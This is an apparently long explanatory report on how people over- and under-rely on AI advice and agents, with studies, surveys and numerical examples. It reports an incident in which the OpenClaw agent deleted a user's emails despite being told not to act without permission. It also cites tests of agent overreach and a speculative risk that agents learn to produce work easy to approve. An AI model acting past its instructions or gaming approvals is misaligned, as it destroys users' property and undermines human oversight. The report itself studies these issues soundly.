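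The model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had seen no results, even if they had seen it outperform them. They also had less confidence in the model, rating it about 2.5 to 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no results. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

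The pattern held in three more experiments, two of which used a task where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Choosing oneself there meant giving up more than a third of the expected bonus. (In the smaller of those two, the effect among people who had watched the model win could have been due to chance.)

The business school model was more accurate than people, but it still came within five percentiles of the truth less than a fifth of the time, so anyone who watched it saw many misses. Users of an assistant that gets 97% of bookings right see far fewer errors that could make them lose trust in it.

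### Before anyone sees a mistake

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Half of the participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it came from other people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards it:

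weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first guesses 143 pounds, and is then advised that the answer is 163, changes their guess to 152, moving nine of the 20 pounds towards the advice.

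In another experiment, Logg and colleagues borrowed a task from *Algorithm Aversion* and let people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

The two sets of results are consistent, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm err, and people in the 2015 experiments who had seen no results also tended to favour the model or were indifferent. The drop from 88% to 66% suggests that people also under-trust algorithms because they overrate their own judgement.

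Studies show little sign that people dislike machines in general. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings were about evenly split. Li and Aral found that an AI label hardly changed trust in search answers, and the quiz teams studied by Gor and colleagues passed up only 5.6% of correct suggestions.

But people can prefer an algorithm and still rely on it too little. Someone who gets advice from one random stranger should generally give it about half the weight, because averaging two guesses cancels some of the error in each. The advice of 163 pounds was the average of 415 people's guesses, and the man weighed 164. It deserved much more than half the weight, but even people who thought it came from an algorithm gave it less than half.

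Expertise can make undertrust worse. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts at work. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. Because the advice was mostly good, discounting it made their forecasts less accurate.

### A little control goes a long way

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to forecast pupils' maths test scores, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

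When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or use only their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. Those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 4.7 percentiles on average. People who could change some of the model's forecasts were also more accurate than those who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

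In a later experiment, how much people could change the model's forecasts hardly affected their willingness to use it. In another, people who could make changes were more satisfied, lost less confidence after the model erred, and were more likely to use it again. Over time, people who could make only limited changes produced better forecasts than those who could make unlimited ones.

A traveller who would never let an assistant rebook a flight might therefore agree if it offered three Sunday flights to choose from. But this model outperformed the people using it, so almost anything that made them rely on it more was an improvement. If people barely care how much they can change, a token choice could also persuade them to use an assistant they would be right to avoid. The changes themselves can also do harm, as when He and colleagues let people edit an agent's plans and the good plans got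 worse.

### What people will not hand over

Surveys of shoppers in 2026 suggest that many people are happy to get advice from an AI system but stop short of letting it pay:

- Visa Acceptance Solutions' *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for products and compare them, but fewer than four in ten would give it access to their saved payment details. The sample was 5,241 people in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*.
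- In a survey of 2,000 American and British shoppers by the fraud-prevention company Riskified, 61% used AI to discover products, but 55% were not comfortable letting it complete a purchase, according to Forkast.
- Three quarters of the American, British and Canadian adults in Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* were uncomfortable letting an agent complete a purchase and pay on its own.
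- In a survey by the consultancy Accenture, 32% would let an agent make the final choice within set limits and then pay themselves, while 9% would let it pay as well, according to Chain Store Age.

In a YouGov poll of 2,080 British adults, 19% trusted agents to follow guidance when making everyday purchases, while 55% trusted a human expert, according to Digital Transactions' *A Survey Shows a Need to Bolster Trust in Agentic Commerce* (2026).

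Several of these surveys come from companies that sell payment or fraud-prevention services, and the answers depend on the question. Visa's report also says that most consumers would let an agent buy things for them with the right guardrails. People may act differently from how they answered once they can use the service.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) covers more of daily life, with a survey of 289 American adults about 45 situations in nine areas. Their willingness to delegate varied greatly with the task. Many wanted what the paper calls bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work but a person approves it or has the final say. People wanted more automation if they trusted the AI, had used it for that task before or expected to save money, and less if they feared losing personal fulfilment.

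Someone who enjoys planning a trip loses nothing by refusing to delegate it. A refusal is underreliance only if the person would have been better off accepting, and that depends partly on what they would do afterwards. Suppose again that 3% of bookings go wrong, a mistake costs €400, and a check costs €0.50 and catches 80% of mistakes. Suppose also that rebooking by hand takes half an hour, worth €6, and never goes wrong:

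| What the traveller does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Delegates and checks the result | €0.50 + 0.03 × 0.2 × €400 = €2.90 |
| Rebooks by hand | €6.00 |
| Delegates and doesn't check | 0.03 × €400 = €12.00 |

A traveller who would have checked the confirmation email loses €3.10 by refusing to delegate. A traveller who knows they never open such emails is right to refuse, even though the assistant is equally reliable for both.

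Users can also lose the benefit of delegating by supervising too closely. Breeanna Whitehead, an AI consultant interviewed in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), describes people who "micromanage every output" and then wonder why AI feels like more work. If the assistant takes 20 minutes to rebook and the traveller watches every click, most of the half hour is gone.

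### What mistakes do to trust

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to track how people reacted to errors. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they had judged correctly.

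The AI normally answered 70% of questions correctly and showed more confidence when it was right. For one group, it answered questions 11 to 15 incorrectly with high confidence, then went back to normal for the remaining 45. For another group, it answered those five questions correctly but with low confidence.

After the bad run, people who had seen the confident mistakes earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for people who had seen no bad run. People who had seen correct answers given with low confidence reduced their bets less, but still earned only 4.2 cents. An underconfident assistant can apparently cost its users almost as much as an overconfident one.

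The last 20 questions show what recovered and what didn't:

| | No bad run | Five confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether the AI was right | 92% | 90% |
| Average bet | 6.8¢ | 5.3¢ |

People who had seen the mistakes could again tell good answers from bad almost as well as the others, but they still bet 1.5 cents less per question. At 90% accuracy, each extra cent bet wins 0.8 cents on average, so betting less cost them about 1.2 cents per question.

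The bets are an imperfect measure of trust because someone who is certain that the AI is wrong also bets a lot. The amounts reflect how well people think they can read the AI's confidence more than how much they believe its answers. One mistake lowered bets by about half a cent, much less than five mistakes did, and that drop could be chance.

Everyday users describe milder reactions. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false answers from language models. Of the 187 who used such models, 68% said they had encountered false answers. When asked how false answers affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small fall and 31% a large one.

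Participants who reported no change in trust may have expected errors all along or may have failed to learn from them, and we can't tell which from their responses. Some of the large drops in trust probably happened during the survey, which showed everyone an example of a false answer. One participant wrote that this example made every answer they had ever received feel insecure.

About one in nine participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted an answer completely if it was acceptable for it to be wrong, but only "70-80%" if it had to be right. Ryser and colleagues call this calibration, but the stakes themselves don't change how likely an answer is to be right, only how carefully it should be checked. The participant may have meant this, or may have noticed that important questions are often harder.

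Experience corrects too much trust more readily than too little. A user who relies on an assistant too much will keep using it and will probably run into a mistake, but one who gives up on it sees no more of its work, so they don't find out that they gave up too soon. If everyone stopped delegating after their first bad booking, an assistant that gets 97% of bookings right would lose about 46% of its users within 20 bookings. Few people are that strict, but even milder caution leaves them with less evidence of how reliable the assistant is.

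### More freedom and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best evidence on how supervision changes with experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in about 5% of turns, and more experienced ones in about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

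Anthropic interprets this as better-targeted supervision. Beginners approve each step in advance and seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The other interpretation is that people are becoming complacent, having replaced a check on every action with an occasional interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

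The two interruption rates don't show whether users stop the right turns. If 100 of every 1,000 turns need stopping, a user who interrupts 90 might catch 80 of the bad ones or only 20. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted to give missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 14%, they had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the 32% applies equally to beginners and experienced users, interruptions to give context or corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns among beginners to 2.9% among experienced users.

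Anthropic's other explanations include that some users may just be changing a default setting they never liked, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. The comparison may also partly reflect which users stayed. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication was averaging about five a day and may have differed from the typical beginner from the start.

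*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes several measures of how well people supervise agents. Applied to Claude Code, they would help to separate the two readings:

| What to record | If supervision is better aimed | If people are growing complacent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless errors planted in the agent's work | Users catch at least as many as when they started | Users catch fewer |
| Time spent on review | It rises with the complexity of the work | It stays flat or falls while approvals continue |
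| Requests for more evidence | They increase when more is at stake | They are rare whatever is at stake |
| Disagreement with the agent | It follows the agent's error rate | It fades as people tire or the work gets harder |

Researchers would learn the most from planting errors, because they would know how many there were to catch. They would need to follow the same people over months and give them tasks of similar difficulty. Anthropic found that its hired testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which is consistent with people becoming complacent, but the finding covers only single sessions. A drawback of such records is that an employer could use them to watch and rank its staff.

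Anthropic concludes from its data that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares an estimate by the research group METR, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with its own finding that fewer than one agent turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures a human's time and the other the agent's. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, and a programmer who won't leave an agent alone with a task it will fail half the time isn't necessarily trusting it too little.

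### Weeks of good behaviour in a test inbox

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, let the open-source agent OpenClaw sort a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 Yue had it work on a real inbox too, telling it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026). The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

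Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue admitted becoming overconfident because the test had gone well for so long.

When failures are rare, a few weeks without one are weak evidence of reliability, and more weeks might not have helped Yue. The real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction while condensing all that mail to fit its working memory. A small inbox might never have triggered that fault. Yue could have learned more from one trial on a full-sized copy than from another month with the small one.

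Experience with short errands can likewise mislead users about long ones. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system which gets 95% of individual steps right "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If a single mistake ruins the job and mistakes are independent, such a system completes 86% of three-step errands but only 36% of 20-step ones. A user who has delegated only short errands has not seen how often long ones fail.

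In Accenture's survey, 31% of respondents said they would feel more at ease with autonomous agents once one had bought something minor for them without trouble, such as household basics, provided that protections were in place. Such a purchase would be reasonable evidence that the agent can reorder household basics, but little evidence that it can change one leg of a return flight and leave the other alone.

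Experience with a system also goes out of date as the system improves. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A programmer who gave up on delegating such tasks in August would have been greatly underestimating the agent by December.

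Changes can also go the other way. In the authorisation tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the rate of overreach varied with the model and the software around it. A company can replace either without changing the assistant's name or chat window.

Suppose an assistant gets 90% of bookings right, and an update raises this to 98%. A user who made 50 bookings before the update and 50 after it, and judges by the whole record, will expect 94% and trust the assistant too little. If the update instead lowers the rate from 98% to 90%, the user will still expect 94% and trust the assistant too much. A user who knows about a major update has good reason to give older experience less weight and go back to checking for a while.

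### Does long use weaken the supervisor?

So far, experience has misled people about the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it also changes the people, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system most needs help. Their argument runs as follows:

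1. The agent takes over work in which people used to look for evidence and weigh alternatives, and those skills fade.
2. People follow less of what is happening, so they understand the situation poorly when they have to step in.
3. They start to approve work on surface signs, such as a fluent explanation or a tidy plan.
4. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it learns to produce work that is easy to approve. That weakens scrutiny further.

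The fourth step is the most worrying because it would harm everyone who uses the next version, not only the careless user. It is also the most speculative, since Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

The evidence for the earlier steps is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who feel distant from the code they have to review, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. But less connectivity during an assisted task doesn't establish that people have lost a skill. To test for that, researchers would have to measure how well people spot an agent's errors, have some of them use agents for months while others work without them, and then measure again.

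Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise a series of actions as the agent carries them out, which is much harder to follow. This explains why people may take longer to adapt, but not why they would fail to. Anthropic's experienced users did change how they supervised, though not necessarily for the better.

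One of their remedies is to have people regularly do the work without AI. This matters more when checking the work takes the same skill as doing it. The traveller can forget how to use an airline's booking site and still read the date on a confirmation, but a programmer who can no longer write the code may be unable to tell whether the agent's version is safe. Programmers also have plenty of opportunity to get out of practice. A later study by Anthropic put the average Claude Code user's time with the tool at 20 hours a week.

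## Which changes to an AI's advice bring reliance closer to its accuracy?

Most remedies that researchers have tested make people more careful about an AI's advice, so they reject more wrong advice but usually more right advice too. Suppose a remedy makes users reject an extra share *g* of the wrong advice and an extra share *h* of the right advice. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice do equal harm, the remedy helps overall when the AI's error rate is above *h* / (*g* + *h*). For example, a remedy that makes users reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers and 5 more of every 100 right ones helps only if the error rate is above 5/25, or 20%. Nearly all the evidence comes from systems that gave advice and took no actions.

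### Saying "I'm not sure"

An AI that expresses uncertainty can show people which answers to check. In a 2023 experiment, 404 US adults answered eight yes/no medical questions and could search the web. Most also saw answers with links from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. For one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

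People who saw the AI's answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8% and impersonal hedges to 67.9%, though the latter was not a reliable improvement. People who had no AI got 74.2% right.

An exploratory analysis compared hedged and plain answers within each group:

| | Right answers rejected: plain | Right answers rejected: hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain | Wrong answers accepted: hedged |
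|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 7.8% | 10.8% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 5.2% | 16.9% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

By these rough figures, a first-person hedge helps on balance if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong. The threshold for an impersonal hedge is about 43%.

This is why an assistant has to hedge the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose it gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. If it hedges at random, only about 10% of its hedged answers will be wrong, and the hedges will do more harm than good. If it instead hedges 15 answers, six of which are wrong, the error rate among them is 40%, and a first-person hedge should help.

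The hedges in the experiment tracked accuracy poorly but still helped. Almost any extra caution was useful because the AI was wrong half the time and people could look up the answer themselves. First-person hedges may also have made people warier of the whole system. People who saw them accepted 56% of the wrong answers that carried no hedge, compared with 67% among people who never saw a hedge, though the two estimates come from separate analyses. They were also less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25). That wariness is sensible when an AI is wrong half the time, but it would be a loss with a more accurate one.

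People in the impersonal group also spent about 23 seconds longer on a question when the answer was hedged. They probably spent some of that time checking the answer. In a preliminary experiment with cited answers, hedges led people to check citations more often. They accepted fewer answers that didn't match their citations, and about as many that did.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". But the people with medical questions accepted most of the hedged answers they saw, perhaps because an explanation and links followed the hedge.

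### When stated confidence misleads

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence is wrong. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice's accuracy, with high confidence for right advice and low for wrong. The labels were reversed on seven puzzles and medium on the other five.

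Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was correct, but by only two points when the label was reversed, and that smaller gain may not be a real effect.

Fregosi and colleagues also measured how each confidence label affected whether people changed their minds. Among people who were right at first, the ratio of accepting wrong advice to resisting it was 0.46 when the advice was labelled high confidence and 0.14 when it was labelled low confidence. Among people who were wrong at first, the ratio of rejecting right advice to accepting it was 0.53 with the high-confidence label and 5.96 with the low-confidence label, so this group rejected most of the correct advice that was labelled low confidence.

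All the advice carried a label, so the experiment can't show whether good labels are better than none. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, and the puzzles with misleading labels may simply have had more tempting wrong answers.

The good labels were also better than any real system could provide, because "high" always meant right and "low" always meant wrong. In ordinary use, a confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The other 20% are wrong but have the same score. Calibration alone isn't enough, because the scores also have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users decide which answers to check.

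Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty is harder to compute for language models than for earlier systems that made simple predictions. One method is to highlight words to which the model assigned low probability. But a model can split probability between two words for the same fact, or assign high probability to every word of a false statement. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found that this highlighting changed people's reliance less than the two other remedies tested, and that people thought worse of the advice. Li and Aral's orange highlighting lowered trust, but it marked conflicting evidence on the web, not the model's uncertainty.

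People also seem to value confidence in advice more than calibration. In a study by Fregosi and colleagues, participants rated advice 2.48 out of 4 for usefulness when the AI was highly confident and 1.87 when it wasn't. Ratings differed by only 0.12 depending on whether the confidence label was well calibrated. A company that tuned its assistant to please users could easily make it sound more confident than it should.

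### Making people think before they accept

Doctors sometimes use checklists, or pause before settling on a diagnosis, to interrupt a hasty judgement. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

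The results for picking the ingredient were as follows:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, and its three designs did not differ reliably. But people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people who had no AI.

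People's accuracy rose 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. On those rough figures, forcing raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by two or three points.

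Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the average ratings differed little. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), although the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could have been due to chance. The correlations are clearer evidence of the trade-off, because people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

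Forcing helps some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effort. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not a reliable gain. The two groups gained almost equally on the ingredient alone (21 and 17 percentage points), so the gap may matter mainly when the decision is hard.

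In later tests with language models, people also became more cautious without becoming much better at telling good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues gave each of 400 people two law school admission questions and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People gave a first answer, then saw advice from GPT-4o. Some saw it with a disclaimer, some with uncertain words highlighted, and some as guidance that never stated the answer. These changes reduced overreliance but also made people ignore more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the law questions. The indirect guidance helped people stick to their own right answers, but it took them significantly longer to read.

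Everyone in that experiment had to answer alone first, which was one of Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs. The other remedies were therefore tested only on people who had already thought about the question. They might help more when someone asks an assistant before thinking about it.

The effect of a forcing step also depends on what people have to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for five writing tasks, along with the drafts it produced from them. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to choose a step and say what the AI must have assumed when it included it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed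 or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Asking it together with the what-if question was no better and possibly worse. Yet users found the what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking users would probably have picked the less effective one.

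No one knows whether forcing keeps working. Buçinca and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes. The students who installed phone apps were much less attentive to warnings after three weeks, and someone who meets the same pause ten times a day may learn to look away until it ends.

### Adjusting to how much the user trusts the AI

A remedy that makes everyone more careful will lead people who already trust the AI too little to rely on it even less. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore gave people different help depending on how much they trusted the AI. Each person worked through 30 problems, either science questions or, for doctors, diagnoses. On each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned who was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

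Those trust ratings predicted whether doctors would then accept the AI's diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The AI then offered reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, or reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason report the following changes at those moments, in cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI:

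| | Trust below 5: reasons for the answer | Trust above 8: reasons against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake the help was aimed at | Rejecting right advice fell by 13–31% | Accepting wrong advice fell by 10–23% |
| Both kinds of mistake together | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The ranges cover three experiments with 20 or 30 people in each group. Showing the same explanations all the time was less useful, and always showing reasons in favour of the AI's advice made the doctors' decisions worse. A forced ten-second pause also helped when trust was high, but a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

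The approach also worked with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. When trust was low, people rejected 65% of its right answers without the extra help and 44% with it. When trust was high, they accepted 56% of its wrong answers without the help and 42% with it.

These are among the few results in which both kinds of mistake fell, but they may overstate the benefit. The comparisons cover only moments when trust was low or high, and the help may have changed who was in either state later in the session. People who got reasons in favour also had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. The wait alone can't explain the improvement, though, because people who always saw the explanations also had to wait and improved less.

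A bigger difficulty is that a deployed assistant has to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with people's trust ratings. No method of detecting low or high trust scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. A method with that score might miss half of the moments of high trust, and half of the moments it flagged might be false alarms. An assistant that relied on it would sometimes give extra supporting reasons to people who already believed its advice too readily.

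The assistant could instead ask users to rate their trust, but few would do so after every question. People in the experiment also learned the right answer each time, whereas a traveller who asks about a refund rule may not find out for weeks.

Even a perfect measure of a user's trust wouldn't show whether that trust is too high. If an assistant gets 97% of bookings right, a user who rates it 9 out of 10 may need no correction. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with what the system can do, which would require good estimates of its accuracy on each task. They also warn that a company could use a model of its users' trust to manipulate them, and they want systems to disclose that they use such a model.

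### Practice and feedback

Training could help if it taught people where a system fails. General lessons are not enough, because the students taught about automation bias and the physicians trained in AI still followed some wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which a prompt when people made the decision improved diagnosis more than earlier teaching did.

People may learn more from seeing how individual cases turn out. The best evidence comes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers, that compared people with AI help, people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 results from these experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked the same papers to see whether participants found out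 the right answer after each case. Only ten of the papers included a group that did.

Berger and colleagues compared people and AI working together with the better of the two working alone. When the AI explained its advice but people got no feedback, the combination did worse (Hedges' *g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations.

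A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn how explanations for right and wrong answers differ. Without feedback, a bad explanation may look as convincing as a good one. For example, a traveller who sees that an assistant's refund answers are wrong whenever they leave out the fare type can look for the fare type next time.

The second estimate is based on 24 results, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. The studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, although the direction of the results held when Berger and colleagues allowed for a range of other features, one at a time. In three studies for which they also had data on individual decisions, people learned to side with a more accurate AI if they had useful signals.

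How long such learning lasts is unknown. The typical experiment in the collection was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. Researchers could measure how long it lasts by letting people practise on planted errors and testing them on new ones a month later.

### What has been tried on systems that act?

In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) studied uncertainty cues, such as "I'm not sure", from what they call agents, in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that these cues motivate people to verify a response, and report positive effects on users' experience. People who checked through the agent's explanations reported less trust and reliance than people who checked information sources, but found the process smoother.

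The people were checking what the agent told them, not deciding whether to let it do something, so this is not evidence about agents that book and delete things. Lower trust is also not necessarily an improvement, since people may have found more errors or just become more doubtful.

The study by Ghosh and colleagues comes closer to testing how people review an AI's actions because participants reviewed a plan, but the plan led only to a piece of writing that someone could still correct. The approval designs for coding agents and errands change who reviews an action and when, but seldom change what the agent says about its uncertainty. An assistant could say "I'm not sure this cancels only the Friday flight" in a permission prompt, but whether this would help people judge which cancellations to refuse is untested.

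There is some reason to expect these remedies to be more valuable for actions than for answers, because the two kinds of mistake no longer cost the same. Suppose people reacted to a 30-second wait before a rebooking as they did to forcing in the meal experiment. They would accept 16 points fewer of the wrong rebookings and, roughly, five points fewer of the right ones. With the earlier figures, 3% of rebookings are wrong, a wrong one costs €400, and refusing a right one means €6 of work by hand:

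- Wrong rebookings avoided: 0.03 × 0.16 × €400 = €1.92.
- Right rebookings refused: 0.97 × 0.05 × €6 = €0.29.
- Time spent waiting: €0.10.

The wait would save about €1.50 per rebooking. If either mistake cost only €6, as it might for a minor answer, the wait would save €0.03 and cost €0.39. The same pause could therefore be worth adding before a cancellation but not before a minor answer.

### Better than the person or the AI alone?

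A remedy can reduce overreliance and still leave people less accurate than if they had accepted every suggestion or ignored the AI. In the meal experiment, someone who accepted every suggestion would have picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, while people with forcing picked it 57% of the time. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges restored most of the accuracy people had lost by using the AI, but people without the AI were still slightly more accurate.

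In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI help did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

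Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%.

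Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average, and they suggest that researchers give both less attention. That may go too far, because their analysis compared different experiments, and an average can hide effects that cancel out. Fregosi and colleagues found that the same confidence labels helped a lot when they fitted and hardly at all when they didn't. Berger and colleagues found a similar difference between explanations with and without feedback.

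The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems have since become better than most people at many more tasks, so remedies that encourage people to overrule them are more likely to do harm. When the assistant is rebooking a flight, however, the traveller still knows things it doesn't, such as whether a Sunday evening arrival is too late. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the person and the AI the parts each does better. The traveller might choose the flight, for example, and leave the forms to the assistant. But only three of the experiments had divided the work in advance, which is too few to show whether this helps.

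Judging a remedy by accuracy alone can also lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an assistant working unsupervised gets 97 of 100 rebookings right. With a forced pause, the traveller stops one of the three bad ones but also refuses five good ones, so only 93 of the 100 decisions are right. Yet the pause lowers the total cost from €1,200 for the three bad rebookings to €836 for the two that remain and the six done by hand.

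## How should the system itself behave so that users can judge it?

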